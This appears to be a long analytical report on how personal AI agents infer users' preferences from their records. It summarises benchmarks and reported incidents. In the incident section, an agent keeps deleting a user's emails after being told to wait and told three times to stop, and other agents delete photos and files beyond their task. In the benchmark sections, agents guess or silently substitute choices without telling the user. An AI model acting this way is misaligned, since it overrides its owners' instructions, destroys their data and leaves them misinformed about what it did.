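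Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, shared her pregnancy online in 2018, using hashtags such as #babybump, and clicked on a few advertisements for maternity clothes. BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that her son died when she was 32 weeks pregnant. According to Kindelan, Brockell's phone was full of advertisements for baby products the first time she picked it up after the delivery.

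A woman published an open letter asking why the tech companies that had noticed her pregnancy hadn't noticed that her baby was stillborn. CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* reports that she had searched Google for "baby not moving". A longer extract from the letter in Aleteia (2018) mentions that she normally posted often but went three days without posting, then made an announcement containing the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", and received 200 teardrop emoticons from her friends.

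Brockell also tried to correct the label by marking the advertisements as not relevant, but that didn't solve the problem. She complained in her letter that the algorithm "decides you've given birth, assumes a happy result", as the Daily Dot quotes it, and switches to advertising nursing bras. If that is what happened, the system moved her from "pregnant" to "new mother", the category that usually comes next. Google's assistant has a milder problem with corrections. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who says he doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

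The evidence Brockell listed may have been split between companies, since her searches went to Google while many of the advertisements came through Facebook and Instagram. A personal agent with access to all her accounts would have all of it, and a current language model would understand her announcement immediately, but the agent would first have to find the announcement. If a user in her position asked for help with her inbox, a search for recent emails might return twenty messages from baby shops and miss the post that explained why she no longer wanted them.

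Google's model also makes simpler mistakes about time, such as treating a graduate programme's deadline as past when it is still to come. An agent tidying an inbox could then archive the application form, and the owner might not notice until the deadline had passed.

### True but beside the point

In all the cases so far, the agent had false or outdated information about its owner. An agent can also over-personalize when its information is accurate, which Google calls "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's example, a user who loves coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Another user, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks.

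*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a test of this. In its basic form, each item pairs a request with one stored preference, for example a request for audio to fall asleep to with a liking for music with a strong rhythm. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions ("support"), or build the whole answer around it ("dominate"). Human annotators checked the 953 items in the test set. The table shows the share of each kind of item that people and models got right.

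| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

Three of the four models did worse than random guessing, which would get a third of the items right, when they should have ignored the preference. The instructions had told them to judge whether it applied. Feng and colleagues also tested several preferences at once, though many fewer than a real user profile contains. People judged every preference correctly in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

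Feng and colleagues describe an "inverse scaling effect", in which more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table supports this only in part. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would do. The test also involved no real users. Researchers decided which preferences were relevant, but a real user might be delighted with a tour of Melbourne's coffee shops.

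The reasoning behind their proposed remedy is useful whatever the scores. People who want something unusual normally mention it, so what a request leaves out is evidence about what the person wants. If i is a possible intention, q the request and m the stored preferences, then

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

Suppose that one in ten coffee lovers who ask for a trip to Australia would like it to revolve around coffee. Of those, 90% would mention coffee in the request and 10% wouldn't. Of the others, 95% wouldn't mention it. If the request is just "plan a trip to Australia", the chance that the user wants a coffee tour is

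(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 1.2%.

The user did have this preference, but their short request made it even less relevant. The agent can still recommend one good café in Sydney.

Feng and colleagues' system, RP-Reasoner, approximates this calculation. For each possible intention, a language model predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what the user wrote. It also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are for this user, then picks the one with the best combined rank. In one test with several preferences, it handled all of them correctly 24% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the best of three simpler ways of prompting. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it scored 73%, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. Reminding the model to consider whether each preference was relevant lowered the score on those failures to 13%, so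 telling an agent to be careful with its memories may make it perform worse.

Part of the fault may lie in how assistants search their memory before answering. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that assistants with a memory retrieve stored facts about the user even when none are relevant to the request. The models then pay too much attention to those facts and too little to what the user asked. Letting the search return nothing would help with irrelevant memories, but not when a model gives too much weight to a slightly relevant one. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises *OP-Bench* for not tracing the behaviour to particular personal signals, and proposes controlled comparisons to isolate their effects.

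The problem also appears in everyday use. In Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, a reporter found that Gemini stopped bringing up old details from unrelated chats once the feature was off. This is one person's impression, but it includes a burden that the tests don't measure. With the feature on, the reporter had to word requests carefully to avoid triggering an old memory. Google still acknowledged known limitations when it later expanded the feature in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *Google Expands Personal Intelligence Across Gemini, Chrome in the US*.

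### Evidence that would expose the error

For most of these mistakes, one more record would be enough to reveal the problem, if it exists and the agent looks for it.

| Mistake | Evidence that would expose it | Why the agent may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| The tickets were for someone else | A gift message, or a birthday near the date of the concert | The buyer handed them over in person |
| He goes to the golf course for his son | Photos of who is playing, or what he does when the son is away | The son took the photos |
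| A popular photo is a painful one | The words of the comments | Friends rang instead |
| She returned the book or missed the meeting | A refund, a cancellation, or her location at the time | She took the book back to a shop, or left her phone at home |
| The couple has separated | A change of address, or a sudden stop in messages between them | They still share a house and email about the children |
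| A true preference doesn't apply | What the request leaves out | The owner keeps all requests short |

Some parts of a person's life produce almost no records. People who use a calendar to help them remember things have little reason to enter what they never forget. A man who has had lunch with his father every Sunday for ten years doesn't need a reminder, so Sunday lunchtime looks free on his calendar, and an agent may offer it to a colleague for a meeting. His location history, if he keeps one, would show the visits, but his bank statement wouldn't because his father cooks the meal.

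A close relationship can also leave few records. Someone who talks to her neighbour over the fence every evening may never have emailed her, while an airline she has flown with once has sent her 300 emails. An agent that ranked her contacts by number of messages would put the airline first and leave the neighbour out. Venkatachary acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that when a user asks Gemini to summarise last month's activities, it may have information on only a fraction of them.

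Losing interest rarely leaves a record either. When a person gives up the piano, the lessons stop, but the sheet music stays on her disk, the newsletter keeps coming, and the practice app subscription renews every year. The agent could notice that nobody has opened the app since March. That would show that she has stopped playing, but not whether she is relieved or still hopes to start again.

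## Whether more records can replace a question

An agent could try to find out whether the woman whose practice app lapsed has given up the piano for good by looking for more evidence, such as a for-sale ad for her piano, or by asking her. It would be convenient if an agent with enough records didn't need to ask.

In *iPrefBench* (2026), Ning, Cheng and colleagues at Apple and Ohio State University tested how much agents can learn from a person's records. They gave the agents vague requests and separated the missing details that the records could supply from those that only the person could.

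### A request with three gaps

One of their examples is the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", which doesn't give the restaurant's name, the time or the number of people. The restaurant is inferable, because past reservations show where the user usually goes. The time and the number of people are ask-only, because they depend on tomorrow's dinner and the records don't mention it. Asking which restaurant wastes the user's time, but if the agent books a table for two at seven without asking, someone may not have a seat.

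The benchmark contains 130 tasks, which agents carry out by tapping and typing on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to a fictional person named Jordan Avery. Each agent receives a list of 3,051 past events from Jordan's phone, such as orders, messages and workouts, and can send questions to a language model that plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks. Agents are instructed to work out what they can from the records and to ask about anything important that they can't settle with confidence.

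Reviewers checked where the answer to each missing detail would come from. If the records gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, the reviewers edited the records until the answer was clear. They kept the answers to ask-only details out of the records. Where possible, they made those answers differ from the app's default settings so that an agent couldn't succeed by leaving a form unchanged.

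Each task has a checklist that covers both actions, such as making a reservation, and choices, such as picking the right restaurant. The agent completes a task only if it satisfies every item. Ning and colleagues also scored the agents' questions on recall and precision. Recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of its requests for information that obtained a new ask-only detail, so it falls when the agent asks about the usual restaurant or repeats a question.

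### What the agents got right

The table shows five of the seven agents.

| Agent | Actions | Inferable details | Ask-only details | Whole tasks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
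| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, handled the phone well but completed fewer than half the tasks. It asked about only 44% of the details it had no other way to learn, and sent Jordan 46 messages across the 130 tasks. Its messages were nearly always clear and easy to answer, so its difficulty was deciding when to send one.

Some details are "ask-only", meaning that the records don't establish them. Kimi K3 got 39% of these details right after asking about only 16% of them. Part of the gap comes from the way Ning and colleagues average the two scores, but the agent must also have guessed some of the details correctly.

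These scores allow a rough estimate of how much better inference could achieve without more questions. Suppose Claude Opus 5 performed every action correctly and got every inferable detail right, but did no better on ask-only details. It would complete all of the 41.5% of tasks that have no ask-only details. In the other 58.5%, it got 51.3% of those details right in an average task, so it could complete at most 51.3% of these tasks. The most it could achieve overall is

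41.5% + 58.5% × 51.3% = 71.5%.

Even with perfect inference, it would fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

### Adding history

Ning and colleagues also varied how much of Jordan's history the agents received. A search program selected the events closest in meaning to the request. With no history, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right. With the 50 most relevant events, less than 2% of the total, it got 63% right. Providing the full history did not improve on this, and accuracy on ask-only details barely changed with the amount of history.

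The design made much of this likely. The reviewers had made sure that the records contained clear evidence for every inferable detail, so a decent search only had to find it, and they had kept out the answers to the ask-only details. The experiment therefore can't show that a real person's records would stop being useful after 50 events. It does show that more than a third of Qwen's answers about inferable details were wrong when the evidence was already in front of it. More records of the same kind won't correct those errors, though a model that reads them better might. (Scores on JARVIS-Bench levelled off in a similar way after the first 14 days of the log.)

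With more history, the agents asked fewer questions and their precision rose, because they stopped asking about things they could find in the records. But Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, so it also stopped asking some questions it needed to ask. This may be because a long history nearly always contains something that resembles an answer. An agent that knows about last month's dinner for two may be less likely to ask how many people are coming tomorrow.

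### Adding questions

In another experiment, agents had to read the request and the history, list the details they couldn't settle, and ask about those before starting the task. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's task completion rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. Its accuracy on ask-only details rose from 41.5% to 82.0%, while its accuracy on inferable ones stayed at about 74%. But the precision of its questions fell from 60% to 43%.

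Recall and precision together show how this would have affected the user. The table gives how many requests for information each agent made per 100 ask-only details in the tasks.

| Agent | Requests | Obtained a new ask-only detail | Didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asking when it chose to | 43 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, looking for gaps first | 200 | 85 | 115 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking when it chose to | 30 | 21 | 9 |
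| Qwen3.8-27B, looking for gaps first | 113 | 69 | 44 |

With Claude Sonnet 5, the user answered 157 more requests to supply 59 more details, or between two and three requests per extra detail. That is reasonable for getting the right dates on a plane ticket, but perhaps not for getting the right lid on a coffee. The extra step made the agent more willing to ask but no better at telling which questions were necessary. An agent that asked only the necessary questions would have obtained the same 85 details with 85 requests.

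### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues read all 175 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. They sorted the mistakes about Jordan's wishes by where the answer should have come from and whether the agent noticed it had a choice to make.

| | The agent didn't notice the choice | The agent noticed it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-only detail | Silent default | Silent guess |
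| Inferable detail | Missed inference | Wrong inference |

In a silent default, the agent accepts whatever the app has already filled in. Jordan asked for a round trip over "a few days coming up", and the agent booked the dates already displayed in the flight app. In a silent guess, the agent identifies a missing detail and fills it in without asking. When Jordan wanted a ride with friends, the agent assumed a group of at most four and ordered a car with one seat too few. Qwen's written reasoning often included the option of asking, but the agent then guessed anyway.

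The other two mistakes, a missed inference and a wrong inference, concern evidence that the agent already had. In the first, an agent booked a Japanese izakaya for Jordan and left the seating at "No Preference" without considering it, although Jordan chooses a type of seat for every restaurant booking and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya. In the second, Jordan asked an agent to record "my usual morning workout". The agent found a long series of morning runs and started recording a run, but Jordan had switched to morning bike rides over the past month.

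At least one of these four mistakes appeared in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen's. The mistakes need different remedies. A rule such as Horvitz's threshold for asking could prevent a silent guess, where the agent has detected its uncertainty, but not a silent default, where it hasn't detected that there is a choice to make. For silent defaults, making the agent list the gaps before it starts is more promising.

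### When habits change or the usual choice has gone

The workout also shows how a longer history can mislead. An agent that simply counted events would become more confident about running with every extra year of records, even though the last few weeks were the part that mattered. Ten of the 130 tasks involve a recent change like this. In another eleven, Jordan's request contradicts an old habit, for example by asking for a premium car on a special trip when Jordan normally takes a cheap one. On both groups, the agents made worse choices than they did on the whole benchmark, though they didn't have the same trouble with the actions. (With so few tasks in each group, the size of the drop is uncertain.)

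In the thirteen tasks where Jordan's usual choice was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as they did overall, and all of them did better on ask-only details. An empty search result is hard to overlook, but nothing on the screen shows an agent that it doesn't know how many people are coming to dinner.

Some agents still didn't ask. One couldn't find Jordan's ribeye steak at Costco, tried ten different searches, and used up its 50 steps with an empty basket. Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another shop. Another agent couldn't get an insulated tumbler in cream, so it ordered a pink one without mentioning the change, though Jordan's second choice was black. Neither agent could have learned which substitute to buy from Jordan's purchase history if Jordan had never needed one before.

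### Records from other parts of a person's life

*iPrefBench* can't show how much a real person's other accounts would help, because its records come from one invented person's phone. Wang and colleagues' study of 15 people who downloaded their own data is better evidence. The additional data improved the purchase predictions and raised the share of suggested videos that people wanted to watch from 53.3% to 61.6%. Most of the gain came from subjects a person hadn't explored on YouTube. For subjects they already watched, the share rose by only three percentage points.

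So data from other accounts helped most where YouTube's own records were least useful. Some of the gain may have come simply from having more data, or more recent data. Wang and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

Wang and colleagues don't expect records to be enough, however many accounts a person connects, because logs leave out the person's reasons and much of their life offline. They argue that a user can supplement the records by telling the agent what she knows about herself, such as that she wants a new hobby. Their experiment didn't test this, because the agents worked only from the downloaded data.

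Access to another account can sometimes let an agent infer a detail it would otherwise have to ask about. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a user who drinks strong coffee in the morning but can tolerate only weak coffee in the afternoon. She asks an agent to order her a coffee for a meeting on the 26th but doesn't give the time. In the benchmark, the agent should ask her when the meeting is. If it could read her calendar, it might find the time there, but with only a thousand more of her coffee orders, it would still have to ask. If she hasn't arranged the time yet, it won't be in any of her accounts.

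### Three more tests

*VitaBench 2.0* follows 56 invented users, with more than 2,000 preferences between them, through tasks such as ordering food and booking hotels. Agents have to infer these preferences, some of which change over time, from conversations and behaviour logs. With the full history available, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts. Each model tried every task four times, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded all four times on 33.7% of tasks.

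Average scores generally fell as a user's series of tasks went on and the records accumulated, though the later tasks may also have been harder because preferences had had more time to change. Most of the stronger models did worse when agents had to keep their own notes or search the records instead of reading all of them.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models each user's true preferences for the task, which is more than any set of records could provide. The Claude models' average score rose only from 46.0% to 51.2%, and the DeepSeek models' from 44.1% to 52.7%. The models still had trouble applying these preferences, and often picked a popular or highly rated item over one that suited the user. On tasks like the coffee order, where the agent had to detect that something was missing, the Claude models averaged 27.4%.

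*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated Android phone. The models could see logs of a user's behaviour but not the user's profile, and they could question a simulated user who had the profile. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. With full instructions, it completed 94% of the easy tasks and 71% of the hard ones, but it completed only 44.2% of the 86 tasks that depended on the user's preferences.

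About two-thirds of its failures on those 86 tasks happened because it hadn't asked enough, and about a quarter because it had satisfied only some of the user's preferences. Only 2% came from mistaking a preference. In one benchmark task, a user asks an agent to remove "the clothes that I do not like" from a shopping basket. The logs contain too little about the user's taste to show which clothes those are, but the agent kept browsing the basket and never asked. Asking more didn't guarantee a better result, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and completed fewer tasks.

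*KnowU-Bench* also tested three small models on full logs and on a selection of relevant entries. The selection helped one model and hurt another. Adding irrelevant events to the full logs raised all three models' scores, which is hard to explain except by chance. These differences are therefore weak evidence about how much history an agent should read.

*π-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 100 office tasks for five invented users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work with an agent over 20 sessions. Every request leaves out some requirements. If the agent neither meets one of these nor asks about it, the simulated user eventually mentions it. The benchmark scores proactivity, the share of hidden requirements the agent dealt with before the user raised them, separately from completeness, the share of the checklist it satisfied by the end. The highest scores among nine models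 were 67.0% for proactivity and 67.6% for completeness.

An agent's scores on the checklist and on the hidden requirements can differ widely. When the law trainee had to hand over a case, agents satisfied 84% of the checklist on average but dealt with only 38% of the hidden requirements on their own. They could draft the document, but the trainee had to point out what was missing from the file.

To measure the value of past sessions, the researchers removed all but the last task from each group of related tasks. Average proactivity fell by 9.5 points, but completeness fell by only 2.5. The user's answers made up for most of what the agent had lost, though the user had to put in more effort. In the *iPrefBench* tests, the user volunteered nothing, and extra records did almost nothing to make up for the missing answers.

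### Where the benchmarks agree

In all four benchmarks, agents rarely asked questions. Claude Opus 5 sent about one message for every three tasks in *iPrefBench*, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked 0.4 questions per task in *KnowU-Bench*. In *π-Bench*, agents uncovered only 8–12% of the hidden requirements by asking, depending on the model. Agents also did worse on tasks or details when the records lacked the necessary information than when they contained it, in the benchmarks that scored the two cases separately.

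The three benchmarks added or removed different kinds of records, which may explain why their results on the value of history seem to conflict. *π-Bench* removed the sessions that contained the information an agent needed, so performance fell. *iPrefBench* added thousands of events to a selection that already contained most of the relevant ones, so performance changed little. *VitaBench 2.0* added records that included irrelevant events and outdated preferences. All three results make sense if an agent benefits from records that bear on the task and gains little or nothing from the rest.

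### What simulated users leave untested

A language model played the user in all four benchmarks, which makes the tests easy to repeat but removes much of the difficulty of asking a real person. The simulated Jordan always has a definite number of dinner guests, while a real person may not have decided yet, or may give a number without thinking and change it an hour later.

*iPrefBench* counts unnecessary questions, but its simulated users don't get tired of them, so it can't show when a real user would start to answer carelessly or turn the agent off. When Claude Sonnet 5 looked for gaps first, it sent 1.37 messages per task, or about 27 a day for someone who gave it 20 tasks a day.

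The benchmarks also make opposite assumptions about what people volunteer. Jordan never offers a detail unprompted, while the users in *π-Bench* eventually supply everything the agent has missed. A real person might mention halfway through a booking that a fifth friend is coming, but forget to say that the friend uses a wheelchair. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of Jordan's simulated replies and found that 86 fitted the profile and answered exactly what the agent had asked. This is good evidence that the simulator follows its instructions, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way.

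*VitaBench 2.0* and *KnowU-Bench* also set each simulated user's preferences first and then generated behaviour to match. This avoids the problem behind Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which is that the same behaviour fits many different wants. An agent that scored perfectly on these tests could therefore still misjudge a user like the wine buyer, who orders a case a month and would be glad to stop.

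Wang and colleagues used real people's records, but their agents couldn't ask questions. None of the five studies let real owners choose between connecting another account and answering a question. Their preferences might range from answering five questions a day to keep an agent out of their messages to handing over everything to avoid being asked.

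## What went wrong when agents acted on personal data

The users in those benchmarks were simulated, but in 2026 several people reported on social media that an agent had deleted their own or their family's data. Nobody has independently checked most of these accounts, but the best ones include the agent's commands or messages, so readers can work out what each person asked for and where the agent went wrong.

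### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox too. In her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

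The agent started deleting anyway. According to a note in one of its commands, its rule was to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't "already in my keep list". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop in three different ways. It kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

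Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during "compaction". When a long session fills an agent's context window, the software compresses the earlier text to make room, and some details disappear. Reading a large inbox can therefore trigger compaction and lose the owner's instructions. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, so a small trial, though normally sensible, did not reveal the fault. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because Yue had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

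The published accounts don't report whether she recovered the emails. The command moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* nevertheless calls the deletion irreversible. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete her emails.

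### Nick Davidov's family photos

Earlier that month Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Cowork is an Anthropic agent that can read, create and delete files on a user's computer. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Davidov gave Cowork permission to delete "temporary office files". It deleted a folder containing 15 years of his wife's photos, including pictures of their children and of friends' weddings.

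In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes the agent's explanation that, while it was reorganising the photos, its script ran "rm -rf" on the existing photo folder, which it had mistaken for a separate, empty one. The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the trash. If the script had used the standard command "rmdir", which deletes only empty folders, the photos would have survived despite the agent's mistake.

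Davidov tried Apple's Time Machine backup software and ordinary disk recovery, but neither worked. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he watched tens of thousands of files load. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database also records the recovery, but its only source is NDTV's article.

Davidov gave the instructions, but the photos were his wife's, so even an agent that had learned his preferences perfectly would still have been modelling the wrong person.

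### William Baude's syllabus

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and the syllabus for the course he was teaching, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*).

Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) describes the message Claude left for Baude. Claude said it had found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it, and had accidentally deleted a file named "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus" and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It reported this before Baude had noticed anything, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or wanted it to try. He got everything back.

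It is unclear why Claude deleted Baude's files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, writes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files, and suggests a misread instruction, a bug or overly broad permissions as possible causes. But Claude didn't need to know much about Baude to tell that he would want the syllabus, because it was November 2026 and the file's name contained the current term and the word "FINAL".

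### How much these cases show about inference

| Case | What the person asked for | Likely cause of the deletion | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue | Suggestions, with no action yet | The agent lost the instruction to wait | Not reported |
| Davidov | A tidy desktop, without temporary Office files | A command hit the wrong folder | The photos, through iCloud |
| Baude | New page numbers | Unknown, probably a faulty file operation | Everything, through Dropbox |

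These cases show the danger of irreversible actions more than a failure to infer preferences. Davidov's agent mistook the folder of wedding photos for an empty one, so a better understanding of the family would not have changed the command. Baude hadn't asked Claude to delete any files, so his request didn't require a judgement about which ones to keep.

Yue's case is partly about inference, because her agent used a rule to choose what to delete. The rule's cut-off date was only about a week before the incident, and a week-old email can easily still need attention.

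The keep list may have been a bigger problem, because an agent using one deletes every old email it hasn't recognised as valuable. If an inbox contains 200 old emails that the owner wants and the agent recognises 90% of them, it will delete the other 20. An agent that deletes only what it has identified as rubbish would leave most of those 20 alone, because failing to see why an email matters is different from being sure that it doesn't. But nobody has reported how Yue's agent compiled its list, or whether she wanted the emails it deleted. If the agent had retained the instruction to wait, she could have read its suggestions and rejected the bad ones.

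Other reported losses resemble Davidov's. Landymore mentions a programmer who complained that a Google agent wiped his hard drive instead of clearing a file cache. Cross describes a developer who told Claude Code to change only a copy of some files and reportedly lost about 48,000 originals in 103 seconds. The copy contained a Windows "directory junction", a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so some files that looked like copies were the originals. Nobody has independently verified that account.

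### A second snowboard

In the best-documented case of an agent misjudging what someone wanted, an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, a week-long marketplace that the company set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy. Agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented, who exchanged the real goods afterwards.

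An AI agent correctly judged a man's taste but bought him a snowboard he had no use for, because he already owned one. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* quotes a post in which Anthropic said the agent had only an offhand mention of an interest in skiing to go on. Most people who love snowboarding need one board, so owning one is evidence both that they like snowboards and that they don't want another. A system that counts a past purchase simply as a sign of liking could make the same mistake even if it had his receipts. The agent could have avoided the mistake by asking whether he already had a board, but the rules of the experiment didn't allow that.

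There is little doubt that this happened, because Anthropic ran the market, kept records of the deals and published a photo of the man with his duplicate purchase. But a single case shows almost nothing about how often such mistakes occur. The agents made 186 deals, participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. However, the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and each was spending a $100 budget from their employer, so an unwanted purchase probably bothered them less.

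There is much less evidence about messages. The Casualty Actuarial Society mentions an OpenClaw agent that escalated a dispute with an insurance company, after which the insurer reopened an investigation. What the owner had asked for is unclear from this account, and a policyholder might be pleased to have a claim looked at again. Well-documented reports of an agent archiving an email that its owner needed are hard to find. Lucca's test is the closest substitute, but it included no observed case of an owner missing an email.

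### Mistakes that people don't notice

The shortage of such reports is only weak evidence that the mistakes are rare. All three people who lost files or emails found out within hours, because Yue was watching her agent and Claude told the other two what it had done. An agent that wrongly judges an email unimportant has no reason to report a mistake. The owner will discover it only if she remembers the email or someone asks why she hasn't replied.

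People can fail to notice that an agent got them a worse deal, even when they see the results. In extra runs of its marketplace, Anthropic gave each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same items, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

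Twenty-eight people had Opus as their agent in one of these mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If they had all chosen at random, Opus would have done at least that well about 17% of the time. The problem here was poor bargains rather than misjudged wants, but the participants could see the deals they were ranking, while someone whose agent has hidden an email has much less evidence to judge by.

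People are also less likely to post about small errors. Suppose that in one year faulty commands delete 100 people's folders, while agents misjudge 10,000 single emails or purchases. If 90% of the people who lost folders notice and a tenth of those post about it, nine cases will become public. If people notice 5% of the small errors and post about one in a thousand of those, probably one case or none will become public, even though the small errors were a hundred times as common.

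Formal records may miss even more. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). The AI Incident Database didn't add the incident until 18 June, almost four months after it happened.

Some unnoticed errors are harmless, such as archiving a newsletter that the owner doesn't miss. Others do harm that she can't see. If an agent archives an invitation from an old friend, the friend may decide that she isn't interested and not write again. An agent that learns from corrections will also treat her silence as approval and handle the next invitation the same way.

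### Getting things back

Davidov and Baude recovered their files because a service that the agent hadn't touched still had copies. Cross considers this the main lesson of Baude's case, since Claude couldn't reach Dropbox's version history. A backup that the agent can delete gives much less protection. A trash folder helps only if the agent uses it, which Yue's agent did and Davidov's didn't.

Time limits matter too. Thirty days was plenty for Davidov, who knew about the loss almost immediately. Suppose instead that an agent deletes the scans of a grandmother's letters, and that their owner looks at them about once a year, at random times. The chance that she looks within 30 days is

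1 − e^(−30/365) = 8%.

Short-lived copies therefore protect people well against dramatic accidents but poorly against the mistakes that are hardest to notice. An agent could reduce this problem by listing everything it removes and showing the owner the list shortly before the copies expire. According to Ahmed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, has called for an audit trail for agents, mainly to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. The same record would help an owner see what to restore.

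The email assistant Inbox Zero has a feature called Deep Clean that either archives old messages or marks them as read. It recommends starting with mail older than one week, which is close to the cut-off that Yue's agent used. This rule is also crude, but the owner can still search for a wrongly archived message years later. She can tell Deep Clean to leave starred emails, payment receipts, future calendar events and emails needing replies in the inbox. Emails needing replies are probably the hardest of these to identify, as Lucca's comparison with outsiders suggests.

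### Previews

Yue had asked for what is probably the best protection against misjudged worth, a list of suggestions to check before anything happened. How much such a list helps depends on what it contains. Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails* demonstrates an inbox clean-up in which Claude finds 847 emails to delete and presents them like this:

| Category | Emails | Emails for which the preview names no sender |
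|---|---|---|
| Retailers and brands | 312 | 109 |
| Unopened newsletters | 203 | 84 |
| Automated notifications | 198 | 0 |
| Software marketing | 134 | 92 |
| Total | 847 | 285 |

Claude then asks whether to delete all 847 emails or keep any of the senders. The owner sees no subject lines, and for a third of the emails she sees only a description such as "various other retailers". She can check whether she cares about Target's promotions in general, but not whether one of the 109 emails from other retailers is a recall notice for her child's car seat. Claude leaves alone emails from people and anything with an attachment, which should prevent some of the worst losses, but these categories are also based on surface features.

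Few people would read 847 subject lines, but a random sample of 50 would be manageable. If the owner wanted 17 of the 847 emails (2%), the sample would have about a 64% chance of including at least one. Seeing one would warn her that the rule was too broad, though she would still have to find the rest. The agent could also individually list the emails it was least sure about and summarise the others.

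### Limits on what the agent can do

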